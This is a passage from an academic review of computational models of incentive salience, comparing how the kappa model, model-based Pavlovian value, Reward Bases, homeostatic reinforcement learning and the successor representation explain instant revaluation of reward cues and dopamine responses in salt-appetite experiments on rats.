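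A system that plans could also raise the water lever's value at first sight, by computing a model-based value. Some planning seems to require tasting the outcome again. In work by Anthony Dickinson and Balleine that Zhang and colleagues cite, rats that had acquired an aversion to sugar water kept pressing a lever for it until they tasted it again. But Zhang and colleagues can't use this requirement to distinguish incentive salience from planning, because Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Dayan had described a planner that recalculates an outcome's value before the animal encounters it. Zhang and colleagues offer three other differences.

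One difference from planning is that the cue itself becomes attractive. A planner has reason to go to the lever only if this helps it get the sugar, while a rat driven by 'wanting' may sniff and nibble a lever that does nothing. This difference comes from the wider theory, not from the equations. Like the model of McClure and colleagues, the κ model does not explain why the rat is drawn to the lever rather than the food tray.

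The pull also disappears with the cue. In the transfer experiments that Zhang and colleagues describe, cues lasted about 30 seconds, and the extra lever-pressing faded when each cue ended, although the drug or sensitization that had amplified it was still present. They find it odd that a planner would calculate a new value for its goal, drop it as soon as the cue ends, and calculate it again when the cue returns. This would be less odd for a planner that calculates only when prompted, and they grant that an adjusted planning model could fit the data. The brief peaks are therefore evidence against a planner that maintains a steady goal, but not against every system that looks ahead.

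The third difference is that κ changes only the immediate reward. If a planner learns that sugar is now worth 3, it carries the new value back through the chain, and the values of the two cues rise to 2.7 and 3. In the κ model, they are 0.9 and 3. This difference is the easiest to test, provided that the rule about nearness holds. Zhang and colleagues compare their model to a planner that looks one step ahead, but one could object that even one step requires the brain to represent the particular outcome.

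On this view, 'wanting' (incentive salience) operates alongside habits and reasoned expectation in the same brain and doesn't replace planning. The model describes only incentive salience. The difference between 'wanting' and reasoned desire can be seen only when the two conflict.

### What has changed since 2009

The 2009 paper was mainly about 'wanting' something more than its predicted value justifies. Berridge's 2023 paper, *Separating desire from prediction of outcome value*, makes the stronger claim that desire can separate completely from learned predictions, and that an individual can even desire an outcome it remembers as bad and expects to be bad again.

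A salt cue in a sodium-depleted rat fits that description up to a point, since the rat remembers the salt as nasty. But the salt will taste good when it comes, so the 'wanting' turns out to match the outcome. A harder case is what Robinson and Berridge call "wanting what hurts", in which brain stimulation creates intense 'wanting' for a target that delivers only pain. The 2009 equations don't extend to this case easily. In them, drugs that stimulate dopamine take the multiplicative form, which would turn a painful object worth −1 into one worth −3. To make the object attractive, the brain would have to use the additive form, even though the object meets no bodily need and the outcome never improves.

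In their 2024 review, Robinson and Berridge keep the two inputs, learning and bodily state, but define both more broadly. Appetite, stress, emotional excitement and drug withdrawal can all amplify a cue's pull. Withdrawal may therefore contribute to addiction by making drug cues more attractive, as well as by being unpleasant enough that people take drugs to escape it. They cite a report that opioid withdrawal does make drug cues more attractive.

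They also give more weight to context. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave cigarettes during a long flight until landing approaches. Time without nicotine can't explain why craving is low mid-flight, because it increases throughout. Presumably the attendants have learned that smoking is impossible on a plane. Craving is a conscious feeling and may not track 'wanting' exactly, but if context does control 'wanting' in this way, κ must depend on something the person has learned as well as on bodily state, which makes the boundary between the two inputs less clear.

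Two further additions bring 'wanting' closer to planning. Vivid mental images of a drug can trigger it, so a physical cue is no longer essential. Robinson and Berridge also attribute to sensitized 'wanting' the ingenuity that people with addictions show in finding money, locating a supplier and negotiating a purchase. In the κ model, κ cannot amplify these steps because they are too far from the drug. Either the person plans the steps by reasoning while repeated images of the drug keep them motivated, or the amplified value spreads back through the steps, as it would in a planner.

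In devaluation experiments, the experimenter reduces an outcome's value and checks whether the animal still pursues it. Many researchers call continued pursuit a habit. Robinson and Berridge argue in the review that sensitized 'wanting' could also sustain it. The κ model can represent this because satiety lowers κ and sensitization raises it, so the net effect depends on the size of each change. But the model doesn't specify those sizes, so it can fit both a cue that stops motivating the animal at once and one that continues to. It makes a firm prediction only when an experimenter changes one influence, such as by depleting sodium or giving amphetamine, and states beforehand whether κ should rise or fall.

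## The view that 'wanting' is model-based Pavlovian value

Peter Dayan, a reinforcement-learning theorist, co-wrote the 1997 paper that linked dopamine activity to the prediction error. Kent Berridge is the leading defender of incentive salience. In their joint 2014 paper, they treat a cue's pull as a value, as the critics do, but argue that in cases like the water lever this value can't be cached. The animal has to work it out from which outcome the lever predicts and what that outcome is worth now.

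Theorists had long used both cached and model-based values to explain instrumental behaviour, but with few exceptions assumed that Pavlovian values were only cached. Dayan and Berridge propose that Pavlovian values can be model-based too. The cue still elicits approach directly, whether or not approaching helps, but the strength of the approach depends on a value calculated at the time.

### The argument from outcome identity

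If thirst makes a water lever more attractive than a food lever with the same cached value, the brain must have stored something about which outcome each lever predicts. Dayan and Berridge draw this conclusion from an experiment in which a new need for sodium made a salt lever attractive but did not change how rats treated a sugar lever or a lever that predicted nothing. They regard predicting the outcome's identity as the most basic sign of a model.

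Besides predicting an outcome's identity, the brain needs a way for bodily state to set that outcome's value without any memory of the value. Dayan and Berridge compare planning to searching a tree whose leaves hold the values of possible outcomes. For a rat that has never lacked sodium, the tree has no leaf for pleasant salt, so it would have to grow one.

Other experiments support the claim that Pavlovian cues carry information about a reward's identity. If a cue already predicts a reward, animals normally learn little about a second cue presented with it, an effect called blocking. But they do learn about the second cue if the experimenter switches to a different reward of similar value. On the cached account they should learn nothing from this switch, because they receive the value they expected. Peter Holland also showed that rats can develop an aversion to a food when the experimenter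 pairs only the food's cue with illness. Since the food was absent, the cue must have brought it to mind.

These two findings show that animals learn which outcome follows a cue, but only the selective response to a new need links this knowledge to how strongly the cue attracts them. The argument rules out a single stored value for each cue, but a rat that stored separate values for water and food could also tell the levers apart.

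### What the brain must know to apply κ

In an appendix, Dayan and Berridge examine what information the κ model uses. They first rewrite the standard definition of value so that each reward $r(x,m)$, and therefore the value $V(x,m)$, depends on bodily state $m$.

Temporal-difference learning can estimate this value without a model, because the prediction error depends only on things the animal directly observes, which are the present situation, the reward, and the next situation once it arrives. But the learning applies only to the state $m$ in which it took place. If the animal enters a new state, $\tilde m$, the learning rule provides no way to turn $V(x,m)$ into $V(x,\tilde m)$.

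The κ model makes this conversion by adjusting the immediate reward and adding the stored value of what comes next. To apply the right κ, the brain must know which reward is coming and account for both the old and the new bodily state.

The brain must also separate the immediate reward from later ones, which a cached value combines. Suppose two levers each have a stored value of 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$. One brings water worth 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. The other brings a drop of water worth 0.1, followed by a situation with a stored value of 1, so its total is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1$. If thirst raises κ to 3, the first lever's pull should be 3 and the second's should be $0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2$. A brain that stored only the totals could not compute these different results.

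Finally, an animal that revalues a lever at first sight must predict the next situation in order to add that situation's stored value. Ordinary temporal-difference learning doesn't need this prediction, because it can update the value after the next situation arrives.

A brain that has all this information knows how good each situation is in each bodily state, and how likely each situation is to follow another. Dayan and Berridge point out that these two things together are a model. With them, the brain could calculate the value in the new state directly:

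$$V(x,\tilde m) = r(x,\tilde m) + \gamma \sum_{x'} T(x,x')\, r(x',\tilde m) + \gamma^2 \sum_{x''} T^2(x,x'')\, r(x'',\tilde m) + \cdots$$

Here $T(x,x')$ is the probability that $x'$ follows $x$, and $T^2(x,x'')$ is the probability of reaching $x''$ in two steps. For example, if water follows a lever 80 per cent of the time and is worth 3 to a thirsty rat, the lever is worth $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 3 = 2.16$. If the rat learns that water now follows only half the time, the lever's value falls to 1.35. The rat can update the probability of water and its worth separately.

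The κ model is a shortened version of this calculation that uses old stored values for everything after the first step. Chess programs use a similar shortcut when they search some moves ahead and then estimate how good the resulting position is. Zhang and colleagues had only likened their model to a planner that looks one step ahead, but if this view is right, the model actually is such a planner.

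Dayan and Berridge conclude that κ describes how much a cue's pull changes but isn't a hypothesis about the process that changes it. A researcher can choose a κ that makes the salt lever attractive, but that doesn't explain how the rat's brain arrived at that value. The criticism is fair, and Berridge himself helped develop the κ model.

Dayan and Berridge's own proposal has a similar gap. The full equation needs $r(x,\tilde m)$, the worth of salt to an animal that has never needed salt. They assume the brain can supply this value without learning it, and they acknowledge that nobody had yet written a complete algorithm for this.

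### The simplest possible model

Dayan and Berridge's simplest candidate is Ivan Pavlov's idea of stimulus substitution. After a cue has been paired with an outcome, it activates some of the same sensory brain regions as the outcome itself. The animal then responds to the cue partly as it would to the outcome. It doesn't need to imagine a sequence of events or use working memory.

The form of an animal's response to a cue depends on the cue as well as on the outcome it predicts. Some responses look like substitution, but the animals don't mistake the cue for the outcome. Pigeons peck a lit key differently when it predicts food than when it predicts water, and pigs root at a small object that predicts food as if it were food. But when the sudden appearance of another rat signals food, a hungry rat approaches and grooms the other rat and doesn't try to eat it.

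Stimulus substitution could also explain where the new value of salt comes from. Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens while infusing strong salt water into the mouths of rats that had never tasted it before (described in Hsu, McCutcheon and Roitman, 2018, *Parallels and Overlap*). Dopamine rose sharply in rats that were short of sodium, but not in those with normal levels or those that had been short and then recovered. Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch*, found that the dopamine response to salt dropped once depleted rats had received about as much sodium as they had lost. The brain therefore seems to have a built-in way of valuing the taste of salt according to need. If a salt cue activates part of the brain's representation of that taste, the same process could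 value the cue, and the rat would not need to remember salt as pleasant.

A model this simple should predict only a short way ahead. Dayan and Berridge cite experiments in which changing an outcome's worth immediately affected cues that had been paired with the outcome, but had less effect on cues paired only with other cues. A full planner would revalue both. The finding fits a brain that predicts a single step from cue to outcome, although they also mention that the more distant cues may trigger learned responses directly, without any prediction of the outcome. Rats without a neocortex can apparently still revalue salt associations, which also suggests that the process is fairly simple.

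### Outcomes that lose their detail

A model-based value should fall when the predicted outcome becomes worthless, but many cues keep their effect. In one experiment, Holland trained rats extensively with a food cue and then devalued the food. The rats then put their heads into the food dish less when the cue appeared, so they had evidently learned that the food was worse. Yet the cue still made them press harder on the lever that had earned that food, and devaluation did not weaken this effect.

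The usual explanation for such persistence is that long training creates habits or cached values. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the prediction may instead become vaguer, a process they call defocusing. An animal might at first expect watermelon, but after long training expect only something juicy and pleasant. If watermelon later makes the animal ill, the specific prediction loses its value but the vague one does not. They compare this to smelling food on the street near mealtime, when people can feel hungry without recognising the dish. Holland's rats could have had both kinds of prediction at once, with the vaguer one driving the lever-pressing.

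This idea could make the model-based view very hard to refute. A detailed prediction would explain why a cue loses its pull after devaluation, and a vague one would explain why it keeps it. At the extreme, the animal predicts only "something good", and that prediction looks just like a cached value. Dayan and Berridge admit that defocusing makes the two kinds of value harder to distinguish.

They reply that even a very vague prediction can still change in response to information from elsewhere. Someone who reads in a newspaper that street food in London is unhygienic may find the smell of cooking there less tempting, even without knowing what is being cooked. A cached value for the smell would change only through experience with the smell and the food.

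Dayan and Berridge also propose experiments on transfer. If a food cue evokes a vague idea of tasty food, it should make an animal work harder for other foods, but not for a drug or for sex. A cached value, which isn't tied to any kind of reward, should increase effort for all of them equally. Experimenters could also make the animal hungry or thirsty and check whether the cue's effects change by category. Dayan and Berridge expect defocusing to matter more after a learned taste aversion than after a change in appetite or brain state, because the aversion has to compete with older associations to the same food.

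These predictions make defocusing testable, but only if researchers measure how vague the rat's prediction is before they devalue anything. For example, they could first test which other foods the cue makes a rat work for, then make all of those foods unappealing in a different cage, without the cue. If the rat's prediction is defocused, the cue should stop motivating it the next time it appears, whereas a cached value would not change. Without the first step, a defender could explain any failure by saying that the rat's category was broader than the experimenter thought. Dayan and Berridge give no equation for how quickly predictions lose detail, so defocusing can't yet predict how much training makes a cue resistant to devaluation.

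### What would remain of incentive salience

If Dayan and Berridge are right, the critics were wrong to identify 'wanting' with cached value, but they could still say that reinforcement learning already has a term for 'wanting'. A model-based system is supposed to estimate the current value of a predicted outcome, and the salt lever's new attractiveness appears to match the current value of salt.

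However, a value alone doesn't determine how an animal acts. A high value for water, for example, gives a planner no reason to nibble a useless lever. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the brain may act on a single model in two ways, one instrumental and one Pavlovian. On this reading, incentive salience is the Pavlovian process that turns a value into attraction to the cue. The distinction is substantive because it implies that two animals could make the same prediction but differ in how strongly the cue attracts them.

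One experiment suggests that predicting a reward does not always make a cue attractive. *Evaluation of the hypothesis that phasic dopamine constitutes a cached-value signal* (Sharpe and Schoenbaum, 2018) describes rats that first experienced a neutral cue, A, followed by another, X, without any reward. Next, X alone was followed by food. The rats then went to the food port in response to either cue, so they had inferred that A would lead to food. But they would press a lever only to produce X, not A.

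Sharpe and Schoenbaum take this as evidence that A had no cached value. The result also matters for 'wanting', because working to make a cue appear is a standard sign that an animal desires the cue. The rats seem to have used a model to predict food from A without coming to desire A itself. The effect of A may have been too weak to detect, since A was two steps from the food. If weakness doesn't explain the result, attraction requires more than a model-based prediction, perhaps direct pairing with the reward, as stimulus substitution would imply.

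Dayan and Berridge suggest that the same kind of model may also be involved when dopamine drugs or sensitization strengthen a cue's pull. Repeated tasting under a drug could show whether 'wanting' is just a model-based value. Suppose a rat values the taste of sugar at 1, and a drug raises the pull of the sugar's cue to 3. If the drug has made the rat overestimate the sugar, tasting sugar while on the drug should gradually correct the estimate, and the pull should fall. If the drug has instead amplified the step from value to attraction, the pull should stay at 3, because there is no error to correct.

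Berridge's later claim that desire can separate completely from prediction requires the second possibility, because a model-based value is a prediction of how good the outcome will be. The 2014 account works best for natural appetites such as thirst and salt hunger, where the pull and the outcome's value change together.

### Dopamine signals about outcome identity

Robinson and Berridge hold that dopamine produces a cue's pull. If they are right and that pull is a model-based value, dopamine responses to cues should reflect which outcome is coming and how much the animal currently needs it. A cached prediction error would contain neither. Dudhabhate and Costa write in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026) that dopamine signals mostly fit the standard theory in tasks that a simple temporal-difference learner could solve, so only harder tasks reveal the theory's limits.

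One harder task replaces an expected reward with a different reward of equal value. Dopamine neurons respond to this change, according to *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* (2024). *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (2019) reports that the firing pattern across a small group of these neurons in rats indicated which event the rat had mispredicted, while single neurons and population averages did not. However, *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (2020) notes that studies measuring dopamine release with electrodes had not found responses to a change in the reward's identity.

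Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, used fluorescent sensors to measure dopamine release while rats experienced pairs of neutral cues. At first every cue produced a peak of dopamine. With repetition, the peak shrank more for the second cue in each pair, which the rats could now predict, than for the first. When they reversed the order in another group of rats, the response to the formerly predicted cues returned immediately. No reward was involved, so these prediction errors were not about value. Some newer theories divide the prediction error into separate channels for different rewards, but Costa and colleagues point out that these theories don't predict errors about neutral cues either.

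Dopamine also seems to help animals learn such associations. Three experiments in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons during learning. The preceding cues became associated with the events that followed them, but did not gain the value that the cached theory predicts they would. In *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (2025), Kahnt and Schoenbaum conclude from studies of rats and humans that brief dopamine signals carry information beyond overall value.

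This work weakens the view that dopamine only updates cached values. But it is mostly about learning, and dopamine could help the brain build a model without producing the "wanting" that a cue triggers. Recordings made when a familiar cue appears after a change in bodily state are more relevant.

Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats fill up on either food or sucrose solution before the rats chose between the two. Dopamine release fell for the reward the rats had just had, and it rose for sucrose after they had filled up on food. Sharpe and Schoenbaum explain that the dopamine response to a lever changed before the rats had experienced that lever leading to the devalued reward.

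Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found a less selective effect. They trained rats to expect a food pellet after a tone, then gave them half an hour with pellets, ordinary chow or no food. When the tone next sounded, without a pellet, it triggered less dopamine release in rats that had eaten pellets than in rats that had eaten nothing. Chow had a similar effect, though the drop was clear only at the second tone. Robke and colleagues argue that a fully model-based signal should have fallen more after pellets than after chow. But chow also makes a rat less hungry, so a model-based value for pellets should fall after either food. The experiment used only one food cue, so it couldn't show whether filling up on one food leaves the dopamine response to another food's cue unchanged.

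The later results are harder to explain with a model. Dopamine release to the pellets did not fall after the meal, and the response to the tone returned to its earlier level after only two more pairings of tone and pellet. A rat that used a model to work out that pellets were now worth less should have kept responding weakly to the tone. Robke and colleagues suggest that the undiminished response to the pellet retrained the response to the tone, which would mean that cached and model-based processes both contribute.

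The salt experiment by Cone and colleagues is the most direct challenge to this view. Some rats learned a cue for salt water while their sodium levels were normal. When these rats later became short of sodium, the cue produced no dopamine response, although salt in the mouth did produce one in other depleted rats that had never tasted it before. If the cue evoked the taste and the brain valued that taste in the usual way, dopamine should have risen at the cue too. The result counts against the idea that a burst of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens carries the cue's new value the first time rats encounter the cue after depletion. The cue may still have attracted the rats, since attraction could depend on slower changes in dopamine or on other brain signals.

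Rats that had learned the cue while short of sodium did show a strong dopamine response to it. Hsu and colleagues report that this response was absent when the rats were tested with normal sodium levels. A brain that used a model could switch the response off, but so could one that stored a separate value for salt and gave it weight only when the body needed salt.

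## The view that several stored values weighted by need are enough

If a rat's brain stored separate values for water and food, thirst could make the rat favour a water lever by giving the water value more weight, without the rat thinking of water. Millidge and colleagues turned this idea into a model called Reward Bases. They accept that animals may also plan, but argue that, even without planning, a cue's attraction can change the first time an animal meets it in a new state of need.

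### One stored value for each kind of reward

In Reward Bases, each kind of reward $i$ has its own prediction error:

$$\delta_i = r_i(x) + \gamma V_i(x') - V_i(x)$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the amount of that reward in the present situation. Each error updates only its own stored value, by the ordinary learning rule. To value a situation overall, the brain multiplies each stored value by a weight $m_i$ for current need and adds up the results:

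$$V(x) = \sum_i m_i V_i(x)$$

Suppose the water lever has stored values of 0.9 for water and 0 for food, and the food lever has the reverse. When both weights are 1, both levers are worth 0.9. If thirst raises the weight for water to 3, the water lever is worth 2.7 the next time it appears, and the food lever is still worth 0.9. Once the rat has drunk its fill, the weight drops and the water lever loses its advantage, but the stored values stay the same. The rat has learned how much water to expect after the lever, but not which events lead to the water.

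This works because need enters the calculation after learning. Millidge and colleagues describe an earlier model that also stored several values but applied the weights to rewards as the animal learned. Its stored values already included the old need, so they changed only after the animal experienced the reward again. Reward Bases also avoids counting hunger twice. κ has to return to 1 as the learned values adjust to a new need, whereas the weight $m_i$ depends only on the present need.

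If needs stay constant, Reward Bases gives exactly the same values as standard temporal-difference learning. When needs change, it can adjust only the weights of the kinds of reward it stores separately. If one flavour of food makes a rat ill, lowering the weight for food would reduce the pull of every food cue.

### Predictions about single dopamine neurons

If the brain computes a separate error for each kind of reward, dopamine neurons should differ in which rewards they respond to. In the simplest version of the model, each neuron carries the error for one kind of reward. In another version, neurons carry different mixtures of these errors.

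Millidge and colleagues tested this using Lak and colleagues' recordings from 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey. The monkey saw pictures that predicted one of three amounts of juice or one of two amounts of banana. Its earlier choices showed that it liked the largest juice reward best and the larger piece of banana second best. If the neurons carried a single error signal, their firing should rise after the pictures for both of these rewards, and neurons that responded strongly to one picture should respond strongly to the other. But the correlation between the two responses was close to zero, and two neurons fired substantially below their baseline rate after the picture for the larger piece of banana.

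In seven of the 19 neurons, the response depended on the type of reward as well as its value. The researchers shuffled the reward labels 1,000 times and never found as many such neurons. The neurons' preferences were similar in the first and second halves of the recordings. A statistical model in which neurons simply responded to particular pictures explained the data less well after accounting for its extra parameters. Most neurons seemed to carry mixtures, however, which counts against the simplest version of the view.

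The sample is very small, and the monkey's needs did not change during the experiment. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that these data bear only on the separate errors, not on the weighting by need. A brain that used errors about different rewards to build a model might also contain neurons like these.

To examine the weighting, Millidge and colleagues used recordings by Papageorgiou and colleagues, in which dopamine responses to a lever changed before rats had experienced the lever leading to the devalued reward. The Reward Bases model reproduces this change because a meal immediately lowers one weight. Millidge and colleagues fitted two weights to eight measurements, so the match shows that the model can describe the pattern, but it isn't a strong test.

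### How salt can change from bad to good

Zhang and colleagues needed a separate, additive form of κ for salt. Smith and Read (2018) show in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models* that multiplication is enough if salt water has several attributes, each with its own weight.

In Smith and Read's example, a moderate salt solution has a benefit of 0.5 and a strong one has a benefit of 1.0. The strong solution also has a harm of 2, because it could raise blood salt too far, while the moderate solution has none. The need for salt multiplies the benefit but not the harm. Smith and Read work through needs of 1 and 3, and the same rule gives the values for a need of 0.

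| Need for salt | Moderate solution | Strong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

The strong solution changes from bad to good, but the moderate one remains better. A single rule therefore reverses the sign of the strong solution's value and keeps the ranking, so the researcher doesn't have to choose between two forms of κ.

The strong solution becomes attractive when need exceeds 2, and the ranking reverses when need exceeds 4. At a need of 5, the strong solution is worth 3 and the moderate one 2.5. Smith and Read acknowledge this and reply that a living animal probably can't reach such a need. That may be true, but the model's units of need are arbitrary, so the model itself doesn't rule out a need above 4.

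The salt simulation by Millidge and colleagues stores only one value for salt and weights it −1 when sodium is normal and 0.5 when the rat is depleted. This change of sign reverses the ranking of weak and strong solutions, which is why Zhang and colleagues rejected a negative multiplier. A second stored value for harm would solve this problem.

Smith and Read also multiply each attribute by the strength of the cue. At a need of 3, if only the strong solution has a cue, the moderate one is worth 0 and the strong one 1, so the rat pursues the strong one. This follows the Bindra-Toates rule that a need without a cue produces no motivation.

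They don't present their model as an alternative to model-based value. They assume that the cue brings the solution to mind and that the rat in effect imagines tasting it. But the arithmetic would be the same if the rat had stored one number for the benefit and another for the harm. The model therefore solves the problem of the two forms without showing whether the rat imagines the taste.

### Reward as the relief of a deficit

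So far the researcher has supplied the need weight as a number. Homeostatic reinforcement learning instead derives the effect of need from how far the body is from an ideal state. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) define rewards as outcomes that meet bodily needs, and prove that seeking such rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable.

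Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, apply the theory to salt. If $h$ is the body's sodium level and $D(h)$ is a drive that grows with distance from the ideal level, a dose $k$ brings a reward of

$$r = D(h) - D(h + k)$$

For example, suppose the drive is the square of the distance from the ideal sodium level. If a rat is 3 units short of sodium, a dose of 1 reduces the drive from 9 to 4, which is a reward of 5. If the rat is already at the ideal level, the same dose raises the drive from 0 to 1, which is a reward of −1. The same salt is therefore good or bad depending on the body's sodium level.

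Homeostatic reinforcement learning explains why the worth of salt changes, but it doesn't revalue a cue instantly. In the model of Duriez and colleagues, bodily state changes the learned value of an action only through new rewards, after the simulated rat takes the action and experiences the outcome. A rat that had learned to avoid a salt lever would therefore keep avoiding it until it tasted salt again. Duriez and colleagues nonetheless write that the theory accounts for incentive salience, on the grounds that bodily state alters the values of actions.

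van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, remove this delay by storing the amount of a reward separately from its worth. They define need $m$ as the ideal level minus the current one. With half the squared distance as the drive, an amount $r$ is then worth

$$U = mr - \frac{r^2}{2}$$

The first term is the benefit of filling a deficit, and the second is the harm of a large dose. If an animal has stored both $r$ and $r^2/2$, it can work out what a dose is worth as soon as $m$ changes. At a need of 0, doses of 1, 2 and 3 are worth −0.5, −2 and −4.5. At a need of 2, they are worth 1.5, 2 and 1.5, and the best dose exactly fills the deficit. The ranking therefore depends on need, which makes biological sense but conflicts with the fixed ranking that Zhang and colleagues wanted.

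Simulated animals learned both terms accurately only if they experienced the reward at several levels of need. If need stayed constant during training, the stored terms were biased. This is a serious limitation for explaining the salt experiments, because the rats learned about salt in one bodily state and were tested in another.

### Storing what comes next, apart from its worth

Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation in 1993. For each situation, the animal stores how much time it can expect to spend in every other situation, with later visits counting for less. If $M(x,y)$ is the discounted number of visits to situation $y$ after starting in $x$, then

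$$V(x) = \sum_y M(x,y)\, r(y)$$

Suppose pressing a lever leads to salt one step later and $\gamma = 0.9$. The lever's entry for salt is then 0.9. If salt is worth −1, the lever is worth −0.9, and if salt's value changes to 1, the lever's value immediately changes to 0.9. The animal doesn't have to search through a sequence of events, because it already added up the expected visits during learning.

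Revaluation is therefore instant, provided the brain has salt's new worth. The successor representation doesn't explain where that new worth comes from. Its advantage over Reward Bases is that it lets the worth of any situation change, including the worth of a single flavour that has made the animal ill.

The successor representation's flexibility requires much more memory. Millidge and colleagues simulated a room of 36 squares with three kinds of object, only one of which was valuable at a time. The successor representation stored $36 \times 36 = 1{,}296$ numbers, while Reward Bases stored $36 \times 3 = 108$. When the valuable object changed, both adapted about equally well, and much better than ordinary temporal-difference learning. Millidge and colleagues describe Reward Bases as a compressed successor representation that keeps only the information relevant to a few kinds of reward.

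Neither method can immediately use the information that a lever no longer leads to salt, because the stored totals change only through new experience of what follows the lever. A full planner could change that one link and recalculate.

Whether such methods count as model-based depends partly on definitions. Dayan and Berridge consider predicting an outcome's identity the most basic sign of a model, and a separate value for salt would meet this standard because it predicts salt. Millidge and colleagues reserve the term for algorithms that learn how situations follow one another and use this to evaluate actions. Experiments can test whether animals respond immediately when a link between situations changes, but they can't settle which definition to use.

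### Learned predictions and innate circuits

Steven Byrnes, who studies the neuroscience of motivation with future AI in mind, proposed a related mechanism in 2024. In his account, one large brain system learns to predict how well things are going in general, much like a cached value. Smaller systems learn hundreds of specific predictions about the body, such as that a salty taste is coming. These predictions feed into innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, one of which makes an expected salty taste attractive when the body is short of sodium.

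The salt lever produces the same prediction before and after depletion, but the innate circuit responds differently. Revaluation is therefore instant, and the rat never has to learn that salt can be good. Byrnes objects to calling this model-based, because the circuit is innate and doesn't plan.

Byrnes also offers a reason why some values don't change instantly. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food. When the rats were thirsty instead of hungry, they didn't favour the lever in a test unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Byrnes suggests that specific bodily predictions are strong only just before the predicted event. In the Pavlovian experiment, salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, but a rat that pressed for sugar water still had to walk to the dispenser and open a flap.

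In a 1992 study by Balleine, a change in hunger immediately affected how often rats opened the flap to reach food, but it affected how often they pressed the lever only after they had eaten the food in the new state. This fits Byrnes's suggestion, although the smell of food behind the flap could have had the same effect. Salt and sugar water may also work differently, as Byrnes acknowledges.

Reward Bases could represent the same idea with separate discount factors, an extension Millidge and colleagues allow. If the factor is 0.9 for general value and 0.3 for salt, then three steps before a reward of 1, the general value is 0.73 but the salt value is only 0.03. A new need for salt would have a large effect on a cue right before the salt and almost none on earlier steps. Byrnes doubts that the brain discounts in quite this way, so the numbers only illustrate how steeply the two predictions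 might fade.

### A salt value before salt was needed

Reward Bases can explain the salt lever's appeal only if the rat's brain already had a separate value for salt, filled in while the rat had no use for salt, and a weight that becomes positive the first time sodium runs short. Millidge and colleagues assume both. They describe the salt value as "hardwired" and suggest that the hypothalamus may set the weight from the difference between the ideal and current salt levels, making it negative when there is too much and positive when there is too little.

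Innate weights are plausible for a few vital needs. Fruit flies have different dopamine neurons for sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant events, and they adjust their behaviour to their needs without a cortex. In rats, the need for salt controls the dopamine response to it the first time they taste it. An innate weight is much less plausible for money or an unfamiliar flavour. If instant revaluation depends on innate weights, it should mostly be limited to needs evolution has prepared animals for, or to kinds of reward the animal has already learned to track separately.

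However, the salt simulation doesn't derive the weight from the rat's sodium level. Millidge and colleagues chose a weight of 0.5 for the depleted state because it matched the rats' behaviour. Like κ, this weight is fitted, so the simulation shows that a suitable weight would produce the behaviour but not that the brain supplies one. Dayan and Berridge's proposal doesn't show that either.

Learning about salt before it is needed creates a further problem. Animals often learn less about a reward they don't currently need, so Millidge and colleagues use a version of the model for salt in which need also affects learning. The stored value changes on each trial by

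$$\Delta V_i = \alpha m_i^2 \delta_i$$

Learning speed in the model depends on the square of the weight, so simulated rats with a weight of −1 learn about salt at full speed while disliking it. van Swieten and Bogacz instead set need at 0.2 when sodium is nearly normal and at 2 when it is depleted, which makes learning 100 times slower in the nearly normal state. In that state, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and salt worth 0.5, the stored value reaches only about 0.09 after 50 trials. If the rat is then depleted, the dopamine response should be $2 \times 0.09 = 0.18$ to the cue and $2 \times (0.5 - 0.09) = 0.82$ to the salt.

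This roughly fits the recordings by Cone and colleagues, in which rats that learned a salt cue while their sodium was normal showed no dopamine response to it when later depleted of sodium. But a stored value this small would do little to make the cue attractive. The weights used by Millidge and colleagues make the cue attractive but predict the wrong dopamine response. If the rat has fully learned a salt value of 1, its dopamine response when depleted should be 0.5 to the cue and 0 to the salt.

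With their low setting, van Swieten and Bogacz reproduce an older experiment in which depleted rats consumed more of a stimulus that had been paired with salt. Their simulated rat acts whenever a noisy value rises above zero, so a small value is enough. But neither setting makes a cue strongly attractive without also producing a dopamine response to it. If the cue's attraction doesn't depend on bursts of dopamine, the recordings by Cone and colleagues are less of a problem, but those recordings also no longer support the slower learning that van Swieten and Bogacz propose.

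There are two ways to investigate how much of the salt value is innate. The first is to check whether laboratory rats could have learned earlier that salt is good when sodium is low. Byrnes points out that they may sometimes have been slightly short of sodium while eating faintly salty food, but thinks an innate circuit is more likely. The second is to offer sodium-depleted rats only lithium chloride, which tastes like sodium chloride but doesn't relieve the deficit. In the model of Duriez and colleagues, the taste of sodium has an innate starting value that experience can change, and they predict that rats would drink the lithium solution at first and then stop. If the rats kept drinking, the value of the taste would be more firmly fixed than the model assumes.

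### A rival to incentive salience or a mechanism for it

van Swieten and Bogacz present their model as a way for the brain to implement incentive salience, and its structure supports this. Need-weighted values combine learning with current bodily state at each encounter with the cue, just as Zhang and colleagues say 'wanting' does. The critics would be right that ordinary prediction errors can build the stored part, but wrong to identify 'wanting' with it, since the pull can change while every stored value stays the same.

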